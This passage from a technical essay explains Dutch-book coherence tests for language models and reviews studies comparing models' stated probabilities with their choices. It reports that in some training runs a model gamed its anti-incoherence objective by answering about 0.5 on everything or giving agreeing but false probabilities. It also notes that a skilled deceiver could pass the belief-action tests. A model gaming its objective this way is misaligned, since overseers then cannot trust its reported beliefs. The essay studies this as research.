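| if p then q | 0.90 |
| q: the museum is closed | 0.60 |

Each premise has a 0.10 probability of being false, so q should have a probability of at least 0.80. The model gives q only 0.60, and a bettor can profit from the difference. She sells the model a ticket on each premise for 90p and buys a ticket on q from it for 60p, where each ticket pays £1 if its statement is true. This puts her £1.20 ahead. If both premises are true, she pays out £2 and collects £1 on q, which must also be true. If either premise is false, she pays out at most £1. She keeps at least 20p in every case.

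This set of bets is a Dutch book. Stated probabilities are coherent if they fit at least one probability distribution over the possible outcomes, and the model's do not. An acceptance threshold of 0.9 could justify not accepting q at 0.80, but not assigning it a probability of 0.60.

### De Finetti's theorem and the linear program

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that probabilities for a finite list of events allow no Dutch book exactly when they are coherent. It is easy to show that coherent probabilities allow no Dutch book. If some distribution fits all the stated probabilities, every bet at those odds has an expected payoff of zero under that distribution. So does any combination of the bets, which means no combination can make a profit in every outcome.

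For the other direction, we need a way to find a Dutch book whenever the probabilities fit no distribution. Let the n events have stated probabilities p₁ to pₙ. List the possible outcomes in the finest detail that the events distinguish, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it does not. The bettor chooses a stake bᵢ on each event, negative if she bets against it, and gains bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) in outcome j. Her largest guaranteed profit is

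L = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Without the cap on total stakes, she could double the profit by doubling every bet. Finding the best stakes under the cap is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. In the museum example, each stake is a third and L is 0.20/3, or about 0.067.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) works through a real case of a model forecasting a stock's next daily return, measured in standard deviations. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third. A bettor buys a third of a unit of the bet on each narrow range, for 0.2611 in total, and sells a third of a unit of the bet on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return falls in the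 wide range, she pays out a third of a unit and collects the same amount from one of the narrow bets. Otherwise, none of the bets pays anything. Either way, she makes 0.0334/3, or 0.01113 per unit staked.

L is also a distance. It is the smallest d for which some coherent set of probabilities lies within d of every stated one. In the stock example, we can raise both narrow ranges by 0.01113 and lower the wide one by the same amount, and the sum then works out. The proof treats the bet as a game against an opponent who picks a distribution over the outcomes:

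1. For given stakes, the bettor's worst outcome is as bad as her worst distribution, because an average is never lower than its smallest term.
2. By the minimax theorem, she can guarantee the same amount whether she picks her stakes before or after the opponent picks the distribution.
3. If she picks second, she puts her whole stake on the event whose stated probability is furthest from the distribution's and earns exactly that gap. The opponent therefore picks the distribution that makes the largest gap as small as possible.

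If L is 0, some distribution fits exactly, which completes de Finetti's theorem.

Coherent probabilities can still be unreasonable. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent is perfectly coherent. The score L depends on which events the tester asks about. If the tester had not asked about the wide range, the probabilities for the two narrow ones would have shown no incoherence. Adding events to a list can raise L but never lower it, so scores from different lists are not directly comparable.

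### Fifteen models forecasting stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar gave each model the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked about the next one. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. The ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible one and the certain one. The researchers asked each question in a fresh session. The sample had 100 stock-days, two stocks on each of 50 dates between August and December 2025. Across all their experiments, they collected 365,100 answers from 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

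The mean guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making the Mistral model's answers coherent would require changing at least one probability by about 20 percentage points on average. Even GPT-OSS-120B's answers allowed a guaranteed profit of at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. The models reported four decimal places, so rounding could account for no more than 0.00005 of the profit.

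More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Profits varied across models by a factor of about a hundred, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. As a result, profits differed clearly in 101 of the 105 possible pairs of models, but Brier scores in only 32. Some of the models may have seen the actual returns during training, which would distort the accuracy figures. That would not explain incoherence, since betting against a model that remembered every outcome would yield a profit of 0.

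### How the questions change the score

Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B to study the effects of different questions, partly because early trials suggested that it was unusually coherent. These results come from the most coherent of the 15 models, so the others may respond differently.

The model was less coherent when questions linked two forecasts. For two stocks, Andrews and Sarkar asked the 14 questions about each stock and 16 about combinations, such as both returns falling below −1. Including the combinations raised the bettor's profit by 0.0024 on average. Extra events can't lower that profit, so they also compared sets of equal size. Each set had stock A's four ranges and four combinations with stock B. In the "linked" sets, the four combinations divided up one of stock A's ranges, so their probabilities had to add up to that range's probability. In the "dispersed" sets, each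 combination belonged to a different range, so their probabilities didn't have to add up in this way. The profit was 0.001 higher on the linked sets, and a similar comparison across two days gave a difference of 0.002.

Asking about an event and its complement in the same session lowered the profit, while asking about pairs of events with little logical connection raised it. When the model saw all 14 questions at once, the profit fell almost to zero. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested three models on 30 sets of questions about future events and found a similar effect. When the questions were asked in separate sessions, more than half of the sets allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and probability rule. When they were asked in one session, the share fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

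Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting common representation to draw on across sessions. The within-session result is weaker evidence about what a model accepts, because a model that can see its answer of 0.4 to one question can subtract to get 0.6 for the complement, however it arrived at the 0.4. Separate sessions test whether the probabilities fit together when the model can't see its earlier answers.

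Extra information did not reliably improve coherence. The profit fell when Andrews and Sarkar gave the model the frequency of each range over the past 60 days, but it rose sharply when they told the model to count the returns in each range itself and use the proportions as a starting point. The profit also rose slightly when they named the company, and a lot when they added a news headline about it.

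Irrelevant notes from the person asking could raise the profit about tenfold. The profit rose most when the person mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent or expressed optimism about the stock. Notes about a phone battery at 70 per cent and about having had coffee also raised it. If a note pulls every answer towards 70 per cent, the answers become incoherent, because an event and its complement cannot both be that likely. A person's optimism might be weak evidence about the stock, as Andrews and Sarkar allow, but an agent that took it into account coherently would raise some probabilities and lower others to match.

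Sampling explains little of this. For GPT-OSS-120B, 95 per cent of the answers were identical in all five runs, and averaging the runs helped only slightly.

The results also depend on how a tester obtains the probabilities. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked the language model Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. When they took the probabilities from the first token of the answer, the two added up to 0.74 on average, and the model leaned towards "no" on both questions in 196 of 480 pairs. When they asked the model to write its probabilities as numbers, the two added up to 1.05 on average, and it leaned towards "yes" on both in 47 pairs.

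The two methods used the same weights but produced errors in opposite directions, so it is hard to treat either set of numbers as simply the model's beliefs. Andrews and Sarkar likewise describe coherence as a property of responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs. Whether a model acts on the probabilities it states is a separate question.

### Selected checks and complete tests

Earlier work looked for particular kinds of incoherence. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten checks to forecasts about politics, business and other news. One requires the probabilities of P and "not P" to add up to 1. Another requires that if P implies Q, P is no more probable than Q.

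Their score is also a guaranteed profit, but it comes from a market whose prices follow a logarithmic rule. If a model gives P a probability of a and "not P" a probability of b, the score is

V = −2 log( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) ).

For a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, V is about 0.01. For a = 0.89 and b = 0.01, V is about 0.06. The linear program would give 0.05 in both cases, since a + b differs from 1 by 0.1 in each. The logarithmic score therefore gives a larger V for the same gap when the probabilities are extreme. This seems reasonable, because the difference between 1 and 11 per cent matters more for most bets than the difference between 50 and 60 per cent.

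Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if V is at least 0.01. The next table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini failed each of four checks. It also shows the correlation across models between the average V and the Brier score, where a higher Brier score means lower accuracy. The first number in each cell is for questions from prediction markets, and the second is for questions based on news articles.

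| Check | Failure rate of o1-mini | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| P and "not P" add up to 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| P is no more probable than a Q it implies | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| "P or Q" is at least as probable as either part, and at most as probable as their sum | 48%, 48% | 0.14, −0.24 |
| P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |

An inequality is easier to satisfy than an equation, so the low failure rate for implication does not show that o1-mini drew consequences better than it handled negation. Any answers that give P a lower probability than Q will pass, even if the model produced them without using the implication. The correlations also partly reflect better models' tendency to be better at everything. All the models date from 2024, so the failure rates are mainly of historical interest.

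Paleka and colleagues also tried to repair the forecasts. Their program asked GPT-4o mini a question along with a logically related one, such as its negation, and adjusted the answers until they were consistent. The repaired forecasts did better on the checks the program used, but they were not reliably better on other checks or more accurate. Satisfying one constraint does not guarantee that a forecaster will satisfy others or be accurate. For example, a forecaster that always answers 50 per cent would pass the first check.

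The linear program checks every coherence constraint at once. Andrews, who proposed using de Finetti's theorem this way before the stock-market study, emphasises that the theorem's condition is both necessary and sufficient for coherence. If a model's answers pass, no other coherence test can find an inconsistency in them.

He proposes similar tests for choices, based on two other theorems of this kind. Afriat's theorem concerns what someone buys at different prices. Suppose that an agent with £10 buys four museum tickets at £2 and two concert tickets at £1. When the prices are reversed, it buys two museum tickets at £1 and four concert tickets at £2. Each time, it could have bought the other bundle for £8. Its choices therefore imply that it prefers each bundle to the other, which no utility function that always increases with more tickets can explain. If we count a bundle as affordable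 only when it costs less than 80 per cent of the budget, the conflict disappears, so the agent's efficiency index is 0.8. An index of 1 normally means that the choices are consistent, although the index can also be 1 when choices conflict if an alternative bundle costs exactly the whole budget.

The other theorem, by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito (2015), applies to an agent that divides money between claims that pay out in different circumstances, such as the museum being open or closed. It gives a condition that the choices meet exactly when a single set of probabilities and a single utility function (of a standard, risk-averse kind) can explain them all. An agent with coherent probabilities and consistent preferences could still fail this test because it does not use those probabilities when it chooses. In August 2026, Andrews knew of no study that had applied this test to a language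 model.

### Bettors who can combine only a few statements

The complete test is easy for 14 events about one stock return, because they have only four possible outcomes. But n unrelated statements have 2ⁿ possible outcomes, and deciding whether probabilities for an arbitrary list of statements are coherent is NP-complete, so probably no fast method works for every list. Full coherence is also a form of logical omniscience, since it requires a probability of 1 for every truth of logic on the list.

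One way to weaken the standard is to limit the bettors. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a market that gives mathematical statements prices between 0 and 1 and revises them every day, while a separate process gradually publishes proofs. The prices meet the paper's criterion if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The market can give a price of about 0.1 to the claim that a distant digit of √2 is 1, provided that no efficient strategy predicts those digits better than chance, even though only 0 or 1 would be fully coherent. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that meets the criterion and proved that its prices become coherent in the limit, but it is far too slow for practical use. The criterion also allows traders to make limited profits along the way, so it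 doesn't specify how incoherent a model may be today.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, limits how many statements a bettor may combine. It defines a model as understanding a vocabulary to degree (k, ε) if no bet on at most k logically related statements guarantees a profit above ε. The statements must instantiate rules on a fixed list, such as negation for two statements and modus ponens for three. "Understanding" is a strong word for this, and Dragonevskiy acknowledges that the definition leaves out any connection between words and the world. But the measure does grade which consequences a model's probabilities respect.

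If Lₖ is the largest guaranteed profit for a bettor with limit k, the "ladder theorem" has three parts:

1. Lₖ equals the largest distance from coherence in any permitted group of at most k statements.
2. A higher limit never lowers the profit, so L₂ ≤ L₃ ≤ … ≤ L.
3. For any fixed k, a computer can check whether Lₖ stays below a given level in polynomial time, while checking full coherence is NP-complete.

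The first part follows from applying the distance result to each group separately. As an illustration, take the cloakroom rule again, with r for "the cloakroom is closed":

| Statement | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| p | 0.90 |
| if p then q | 0.90 |
| if q then r | 0.90 |
| r | 0.60 |

Coherence requires r to have a probability of at least 0.70. Any three of these numbers are coherent together, so a bettor must combine all four statements to make a profit. The bettor sells all three premises, buys r and makes 0.10/4 = 0.025 per unit staked.

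The smaller bettor can succeed if the tester also asks about q, the intermediate conclusion. The first two statements require q's probability to be at least 0.80, while the last two require it to be at most 0.70. The model can't satisfy both, so whatever it answers, the bettor can profit from some group of three statements. Without q, only a larger group would reveal the error.

### How doubt adds up along a derivation

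The bounds on q and r come from the rule that the conclusion of a valid argument can be no more doubtful than its premises put together, which the American philosopher Ernest Adams set out in *The Logic of Conditionals* (1975). Dragonevskiy extends this to a model that breaks each individual rule by at most δ. Suppose that a derivation starts from a statement ψ₀ and reaches ψₙ in n steps, and each step uses at most m additional premises with probabilities of at least 1 − ε. Then

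1 − P(ψₙ) ≤ (1 − P(ψ₀)) + n(mε + δ).

For example, if ψ₀ has probability 0.95, each of five steps uses one rule with probability at least 0.98, and δ = 0.01, the model's doubt about the conclusion can be at most 0.05 + 5 × (0.02 + 0.01) = 0.20, so its probability for the conclusion must be at least 0.80. With twenty steps, the minimum falls to 0.35.

The inequality sets only a minimum probability for a derived claim, so it does not support Dragonevskiy's conclusion that a bettor can profit from a model that is overconfident about one. If p has a probability of 0.90 and the museum rule 0.98, any probability for q between 0.88 and 0.98 is coherent. The museum may be closed for other reasons, so a bettor has no sure profit against a model that assigns q a probability of 0.98. The bound can reveal that a model assigns too low a probability to a derived claim, but not that it fails to account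 for the uncertainty of the derivation.

### Training on authors who disagree

According to another theorem in the preprint, training on text is one source of incoherence. Suppose one author wrote half the texts about a museum and always says that it closes on Mondays, while another wrote the other half and always denies it. Suppose also that the first wrote 80 per cent of the formal texts and 20 per cent of the informal ones. A model that has learned these texts perfectly gives the same claim a probability of 0.8 in a formal context and 0.2 in an informal one.

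In general, if the first author wrote a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the texts in one style and (1 − ρ)/2 of those in the other, the two probabilities differ by ρ. A bettor who sells one ticket on the claim at the higher price and buys one at the lower price makes ρ, or ρ/2 per unit staked. Here ρ is 0.6, so she makes 0.3 per unit staked. More text from the same authors would not reduce this profit, because the model's predictions are already exactly right.

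One can object that the model does nothing irrational, since style is evidence about who is writing and the model's task was to predict the text. Dragonevskiy accepts this but replies that a user's style is no evidence about the museum, so an assistant should give the same answer in both styles. The usual training objective never compares the answers to one question in two contexts, and he concludes that the gap can be closed only by adding a term that does.

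The theorem explains how a model could end up with separate sets of probabilities, each coherent on its own, much like the rows of Elga and Rayo's access table. It does not show that any particular chat assistant has this defect, because later training on feedback may reward giving the same answer in both styles.

### Training a model against a bettor

Dragonevskiy first measured four models with between 1.5 and 7 billion weights. Each answered questions in two Russian formats and one English format. He had decided beforehand to end the project if the median profit within a format was below 0.05 for every model. The medians ranged from 0.000 to 0.024, which met that condition. He reports that the original hypothesis failed and calls the rest of his analysis of this experiment exploratory.

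That analysis found more incoherence between formats. Betting on the same statement in a Russian yes/no format and an English true/false format made an average profit of 0.15 against the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 0.064 against the 7B model from the same family. The profit was lowest against the 3B model, at 0.021, so it did not fall steadily with size. Against the 7B model, the median profit on negations and paraphrases was close to zero for capital cities and people's ages, but above 0.4 for the heights of mountains and the lengths of rivers.

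Bets on modus ponens had median profits of about 0.5 at both 3B and 7B, which is less alarming than it looks. Even a model that assigns probability 1 to p and to "if p then q", and 0 to q, loses only a third of a unit per unit staked. A profit of 0.5 must have another source, such as a model assigning low probabilities to both "today is Monday" and "if today is Monday, the museum is closed". In classical logic these can't both be false, but in ordinary English they can, and Dragonevskiy himself warns that natural-language conditionals make this result hard to interpret.

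He then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to reduce the profit a bettor could make from negations and from differences between formats. In the first experiment, the median profit on new negation questions fell to 0.003, compared with 0.33 for models trained only to answer factual questions. But in two of the four runs, the model learned to avoid losing bets in ways that require no knowledge, either by answering about 0.5 on everything or by giving extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but not with the facts.

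The second experiment added a penalty based on the Brier score for statements whose truth was known. These are the averages over ten runs, along with the untrained model's scores.

| Measure | Untrained | Factual training only | With bettor and Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit on negations | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Mean profit between formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Mean profit on transitivity | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
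| Accuracy on new facts | 0.553 | 0.832 | 0.848 |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 0.730 | 0.940 | 0.914 |

Eight of the ten runs met the stability criterion. Coherence need not reduce accuracy, because moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, measured by squared distance, improves their total Brier score whichever statements are true. If a model gives both a statement and its negation a probability of 0.6, the squared errors add up to 0.52, and changing both to 0.5 reduces the total to 0.50. The forecast for one statement can still get worse, since the squared error on the true one rises from 0.16 to 0.25.

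The training used only pairs of statements, but its effect carried over to transitive inferences, such as concluding that A is higher than C from the claims that A is higher than B and B is higher than C. A bettor must combine all three statements to find an error of this kind. The transfer to transitivity contradicts Dragonevskiy's prediction, based on the ladder theorem, that training at one level would not carry over to the next, although in the first experiment it did not clearly carry over to conjunctions. The theorem describes which errors each bettor can find, so it gives no strong reason to expect learning to stop at the same boundary.

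With only the Brier penalty and no bettor, the median profit on negations fell from 0.282 to 0.118, but the profit between formats did not fall. The bettor therefore seems to have improved the agreement between formats. On negation, the Brier penalty alone accounts for more than half of the reduction, and the bettor removed nearly all of the remaining profit. The main effects also appeared in a model from another family, Phi-3.5-mini. When Dragonevskiy tested that model with a new Russian phrase for negation, the median profit was 0.005, compared with 0.126 without the bettor. The 0.005 was still higher than the profit for the phrase used in training, so part of what the model learned was specific to the wording.

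Training was less successful at 7B. The profit on negations fell to zero, but the improvement between formats narrowly missed its target, and one of four runs dropped to 51 per cent accuracy on facts, about what guessing would achieve. Four later runs with different settings avoided this collapse, but four runs are too few to show that the problem is solved. Dragonevskiy set the success criteria before each main experiment but kept them in his own files instead of a public registry, so outsiders cannot verify the dates.

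He also found that the original 7B model gave almost every statement a probability near 0 or 1, including statements about invented people and things. The low profits from betting against it within each format therefore came partly from its certainty. SmolLM3-3B, a model from a different family, was more confident about real things than about invented ones.

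## Comparing what a model says with what it decides

A model may state probabilities that a bettor can't exploit and still ignore them when it plans the tourist's day. To find out whether a consequence the model accepts in words also guides its choices, a tester has to compare its statements with its choices. This is difficult because a choice depends on the model's goals as well as its beliefs.

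With the earlier values, a museum visit is worth 10 if the museum is open and −5 if it is closed, and a walk in the park is worth 4. If the museum is closed with probability c, the visit has an expected value of 10 − 15c, which is higher than the park's when c is below 0.4. A model that recommends the museum may therefore think the museum is probably open. But the model may instead value a visit to the closed museum at 4, because of the stroll there. The visit then has an expected value of 10 − 6c, which is never less than 4, so the model can recommend the museum whatever it believes. The recommendation alone cannot show which explanation is right. Lipman's method avoids this problem by keeping the options fixed and changing what the agent knows. Four recent studies instead estimate a model's beliefs separately, from its statements or its internal activity, and check whether its choices fit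 them.

### A declined bet and its explanations

Suppose a model gives "today is Monday" a probability of 0.90 and the museum rule, "if today is Monday, the museum is closed", a probability of 0.95, with "if" in its classical sense. To be coherent, it must then give "the museum is closed" a probability of at least 0.85. If the model meant that the museum is closed on 95 per cent of Mondays, the minimum would be 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, so the ambiguity of "if" hardly matters. A tester offers the model a ticket that costs 70p and pays £1 if the museum is closed. By the model's own probabilities, the ticket should pay at least 85p on average, but the model declines it.

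The model may have failed to infer q. There are other explanations, and each needs its own control:

| Possible explanation | Control | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The model has not inferred q | Point out that the premises make q at least 85 per cent likely, then offer the ticket again | It buys the ticket |
| It dislikes betting | Offer the same stakes on p | It declines that ticket too |
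| It is following an instruction, such as not to encourage gambling | Remove the instruction, or present the same stakes as an ordinary travel decision | It acts on q |
| Its answers vary by chance | Repeat the offer in a hundred fresh sessions | It buys the ticket in many of them |

Offering the same stakes on p is a good but imperfect control. At 70 pence, the ticket on p has an expected profit of 20 pence, while the ticket on q may have only 15. A cautious model that buys only when the expected profit is at least 18 pence would buy the first and decline the second, even if it had not missed any consequence of its statements. The tester can check for this by offering a ticket at the same price on drawing a red ball from a box of 100, 85 of them red. If the model buys that ticket and declines the one on q, caution about money cannot explain the difference. A preference for known odds still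 could, since many people have one and a model may have learned it from their writing. But that preference should also make the model less willing to buy the ticket on p.

If the model passes all these controls and still declines the ticket on q, the tester needs to ask for its probability for q in a separate session. If its answer is 0.60, its choice agrees with its statement, and the fault is an incoherence among its stated probabilities that a Dutch book would expose. If its answer is 0.88, it has drawn the consequence in words but does not act on it. To tell these cases apart, the tester must measure the model's stated probabilities for the premises and for q, as well as its choice. A study that measures only q and the choice tests whether a belief and an act agree, and would miss a model that is wrong about q in both.

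### Bets on forecasting questions

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, compared stated probabilities with bets on 366 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. They obtained each probability in two ways, from the first token of a true-or-false answer and from a number the model wrote after an analysis. In a separate prompt, they gave the model $100 and the market's probability, and told it to maximise either its average winnings or the average logarithm of its capital. To meet the logarithmic goal, a model whose probability b is higher than the market's probability m should stake a share (b − m)/(1 − m) of its money on "yes". If b is 0.60 and m is 0.45, it should stake about $27.

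In every condition, all seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, bet on the side favoured by their own probabilities at most 79 per cent of the time. In many conditions, the GPT models bet on the wrong side more than half the time. With the logarithmic goal, most models would have come closer to their ideal bets by betting nothing.

The design excludes several explanations. The prompt required a bet, so a dislike of betting could not lead to a refusal. To check that the models could work out a good bet, Pal and colleagues offered them favourable odds on a fair coin. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly, but Gemma 2 9B chose the wrong side in two of four tests. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because each model's choices of side under the two goals correlated at about 0.85 to 0.90.

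Other differences between the two prompts are harder to dismiss. Only the betting prompt mentioned the market's probability, which is evidence about the event. That could justify smaller bets but not bets on the wrong side, since a model that moves its estimate from 0.60 halfway towards a market probability of 0.45 should still bet on "yes". The betting prompt also told the model to form its own estimate first, which may have differed from its earlier one, especially when the earlier answer was a single token. Finally, the sample prompt that Pal and colleagues print for these questions has an example of a bet on "yes" but none on "no", whereas the coin prompt has both. A model biased towards the example would bet against many of its own probabilities, and would do so consistently under both goals.

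The bets test only whether a belief and an act agree, because none of the model's other statements implies the answer to a question. Another experiment in the same study tests a consequence but involves no decision. The researchers showed the models part of a medical record, asked whether the patient had diabetes, and then revealed the remaining measurements. A model's first probability and its estimates of how likely the new measurements are, with and without diabetes, determine what its revised probability should be. For example, a model that starts at 0.30 and estimates that the measurements are three times as likely in a patient with diabetes as in one without should move to about 0.56. The typical error was about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every model except GPT-4o, the revised probabilities predicted the diagnosis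 less well than the first ones.

### Diagnoses that reveal more than the stated probability

A model's stated probability of an event should reflect all the information about the event that the model uses in its decision. For example, a model might give each of 100 patients a 0.30 probability of heart disease and diagnose the disease in 40 of them. Suppose 20 of those 40 are ill, and 10 of the other 60. The probability of 0.30 is then right for the whole group, but 50% of the diagnosed patients are ill, compared with about 17% of the rest. The model's decisions must therefore draw on information that its stated probability leaves out.

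Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, turned this idea into a test that does not depend on the model's goals. A model that hates to miss a diagnosis would diagnose more of the 100 patients, but this would not help it pick out the ill ones. In an agent that acts on its stated probability, the decision therefore adds nothing to a prediction of who is ill:

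Pr(ill | stated probability, decision) = Pr(ill | stated probability).

The proof covers a broad class of agents that approximately maximise expected utility, with some randomness in their choices. It also covers agents that weigh losses more heavily than gains, so risk aversion alone cannot explain a failure.

The same class of agents must also satisfy monotonicity. As the stated probability of illness rises, the model's choices must shift towards actions that are better when the patient is ill. If a model meets both conditions, some agent of roughly this kind could hold the stated probabilities and produce the same data. That does not prove that the model holds those probabilities, and a sufficiently skilled deceiver could also meet both conditions.

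Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. They sampled 200 cases for each task and repeated each case five times. The model gave a probability in one session and, in another, chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained information about the patient's condition that the stated probabilities lacked, though usually not much. Adding the decision reduced the error in predicting the condition by an average of 4.9 per cent for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 5.1 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 15.2 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. Monotonicity clearly held in nine combinations and clearly failed in one, Llama 4 Scout on fever. The other six were compatible with a weaker form of monotonicity,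 in which choices need not shift at every step.

A model can fail the information test without having a second, hidden belief. If it rounds both 0.26 and 0.34 to 0.30 when it reports a probability, but uses the exact figures when it decides, its decision will contain extra information even though both outputs come from the same belief. A model that follows a rule of always diagnosing heart disease in patients over 70 would also fail, because age predicts heart disease. Yamin and colleagues count such a rule as part of the model's belief, since a test based on outputs cannot distinguish a rule from a belief.

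This test also compares a belief with an act. A separate check tests whether one of the model's probabilities follows from others, without involving a decision. Suppose a further finding is equally likely to be present or absent, and the model gives the patient a 0.60 probability of illness with it and 0.20 without it. Its probability before the finding is known should then be the average, 0.40. The models usually broke this rule by substantially more than a statistical baseline did, and those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well here. A model's decisions can therefore largely match its stated probabilities even when those probabilities are inconsistent with each other.

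### One degree of belief for sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder ask whether one number, inferred from some of a model's answers about a case, predicts its other answers. They do not treat any single answer as the model's belief. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in transcripts of a party game, and forecasting the results of social-science experiments. For each case, nine models each gave three probability judgements and made 13 decisions.

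The statistical model gives each case a degree of belief z between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no decision, it assumes that

log-odds of choosing "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z,

where the log-odds of a probability x are log(x/(1 − x)). The numbers α and β depend on the prompt but are the same for all cases, and β must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without a restriction of this kind, a single number could encode any behaviour at all.

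Smolin and Wilder fitted these values on one group of cases and tested them on new ones. They inferred z from the three judgements to predict the decisions, then inferred it from the decisions to predict the judgements. They measured how often the predictions ranked two cases in the right order, where guessing would give 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number, or allowing a more flexible relation between belief and choice, did not noticeably improve the predictions.

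The study also controls for dislike of betting. One prompt told the model to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least one third. Another made a missed case twice as bad as a needless test, and a third offered a bet that gained two points or lost one. An agent that maximises its expected payoff should act at the same degree of belief in all three. When the framing affected weaker models, it often raised their threshold for betting, which may simply be caution. A statistical model fitted to the strongest models' choices under two of these descriptions also predicted their choices under the third. For the strongest models, a single stated probability provided over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

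A very simple program would also pass. If it based all sixteen answers about kidney disease on the patient's age, one number would predict them perfectly. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that their evidence concerns only how well belief predicts behaviour, and that someone could accept all of it and still deny that the models believe anything.

The prompts with a stated threshold come closest to testing an inference. A model that estimates the probability of disease at 0.40 and is told to screen at one third or above has to apply that rule to its own estimate. But the study includes no prompts about two events where one implies the other, so a model could score just as well with a stable degree of belief in q that is far too low given its premises.

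### A move into a known wall

An agent may walk into a wall because it wrongly believes the way is clear, because it doesn't aim to reach the goal, or because it has a correct belief and that aim but acts on neither. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate these explanations for gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. At every step it received the whole grid as text and moved up, down, left or right. The main analysis covers 3,194 moves.

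The researchers estimated what the model believed about its position, the key and the door using probes, small programs trained to read such facts from a model's internal activations. They estimated how much the model valued each position by finding the values that best explained its moves. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best move under these estimates minus that of the move the model made. In an invented example from the study, moving up has an expected value of 3.95 and moving right has 2.47, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 1.48. Uncertainty about the position does not count towards the gap, because the gap compares the model's move with the best move given that uncertainty.

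The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning first, and 0.268 after reasoning. The probes read the position less accurately after reasoning, identifying the exact cell in 13.1 per cent of new cases, compared with 34.8 per cent before. In the steps where every probe was right both times, the gap still fell from 0.514 to 0.288. On these figures, reasoning brought the moves closer to the estimated beliefs and values without making the estimated beliefs more precise.

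The size of the change is uncertain because the values are rough estimates. They predicted 29.2 per cent of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after it, while guessing among four moves would get 25 per cent right. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from errors in the estimated values. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so the gaps of 0.467 and 0.268 may not be on quite the same scale.

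Three of the model's mistakes come closer to a test of logical consequence than anything else in the four studies. In each, the model moved into a wall, although it correctly reported in a separate query that the way was blocked. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it is, so the report and the rules of the grid imply that the move is useless. But the researchers picked these three cases from the failures, and answering the query may have brought out a fact that the model did not use when it moved.

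Okcu and colleagues also tracked the model's preferred move as it reasoned, by cutting the reasoning short at many points and forcing an answer. The preferred move changed 682 times, and the correctness of the model's reports about nearby walls, the key and the door changed in only 14 of those cases (2.1 per cent). In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all six reports stayed correct. The model may have missed an inference in these cases rather than ignored a conclusion it had accepted. The reports cover the premises of a plan, but the best move also depends on the route, and a model that knows where the nearby walls are can still work out the wrong way to the key. To distinguish the two, a tester would also have to ask about the conclusion, for example whether the shortest route to the key begins with a move up.

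### Shared beliefs or partly separate processes

The results support two descriptions of language models that seem to conflict. One is that capable models have beliefs in a useful sense, because a single degree of belief predicts both what they say and what they do. The other is that statements and decisions come from partly separate processes, so a model's answer to a question is only weak evidence of how it will act.

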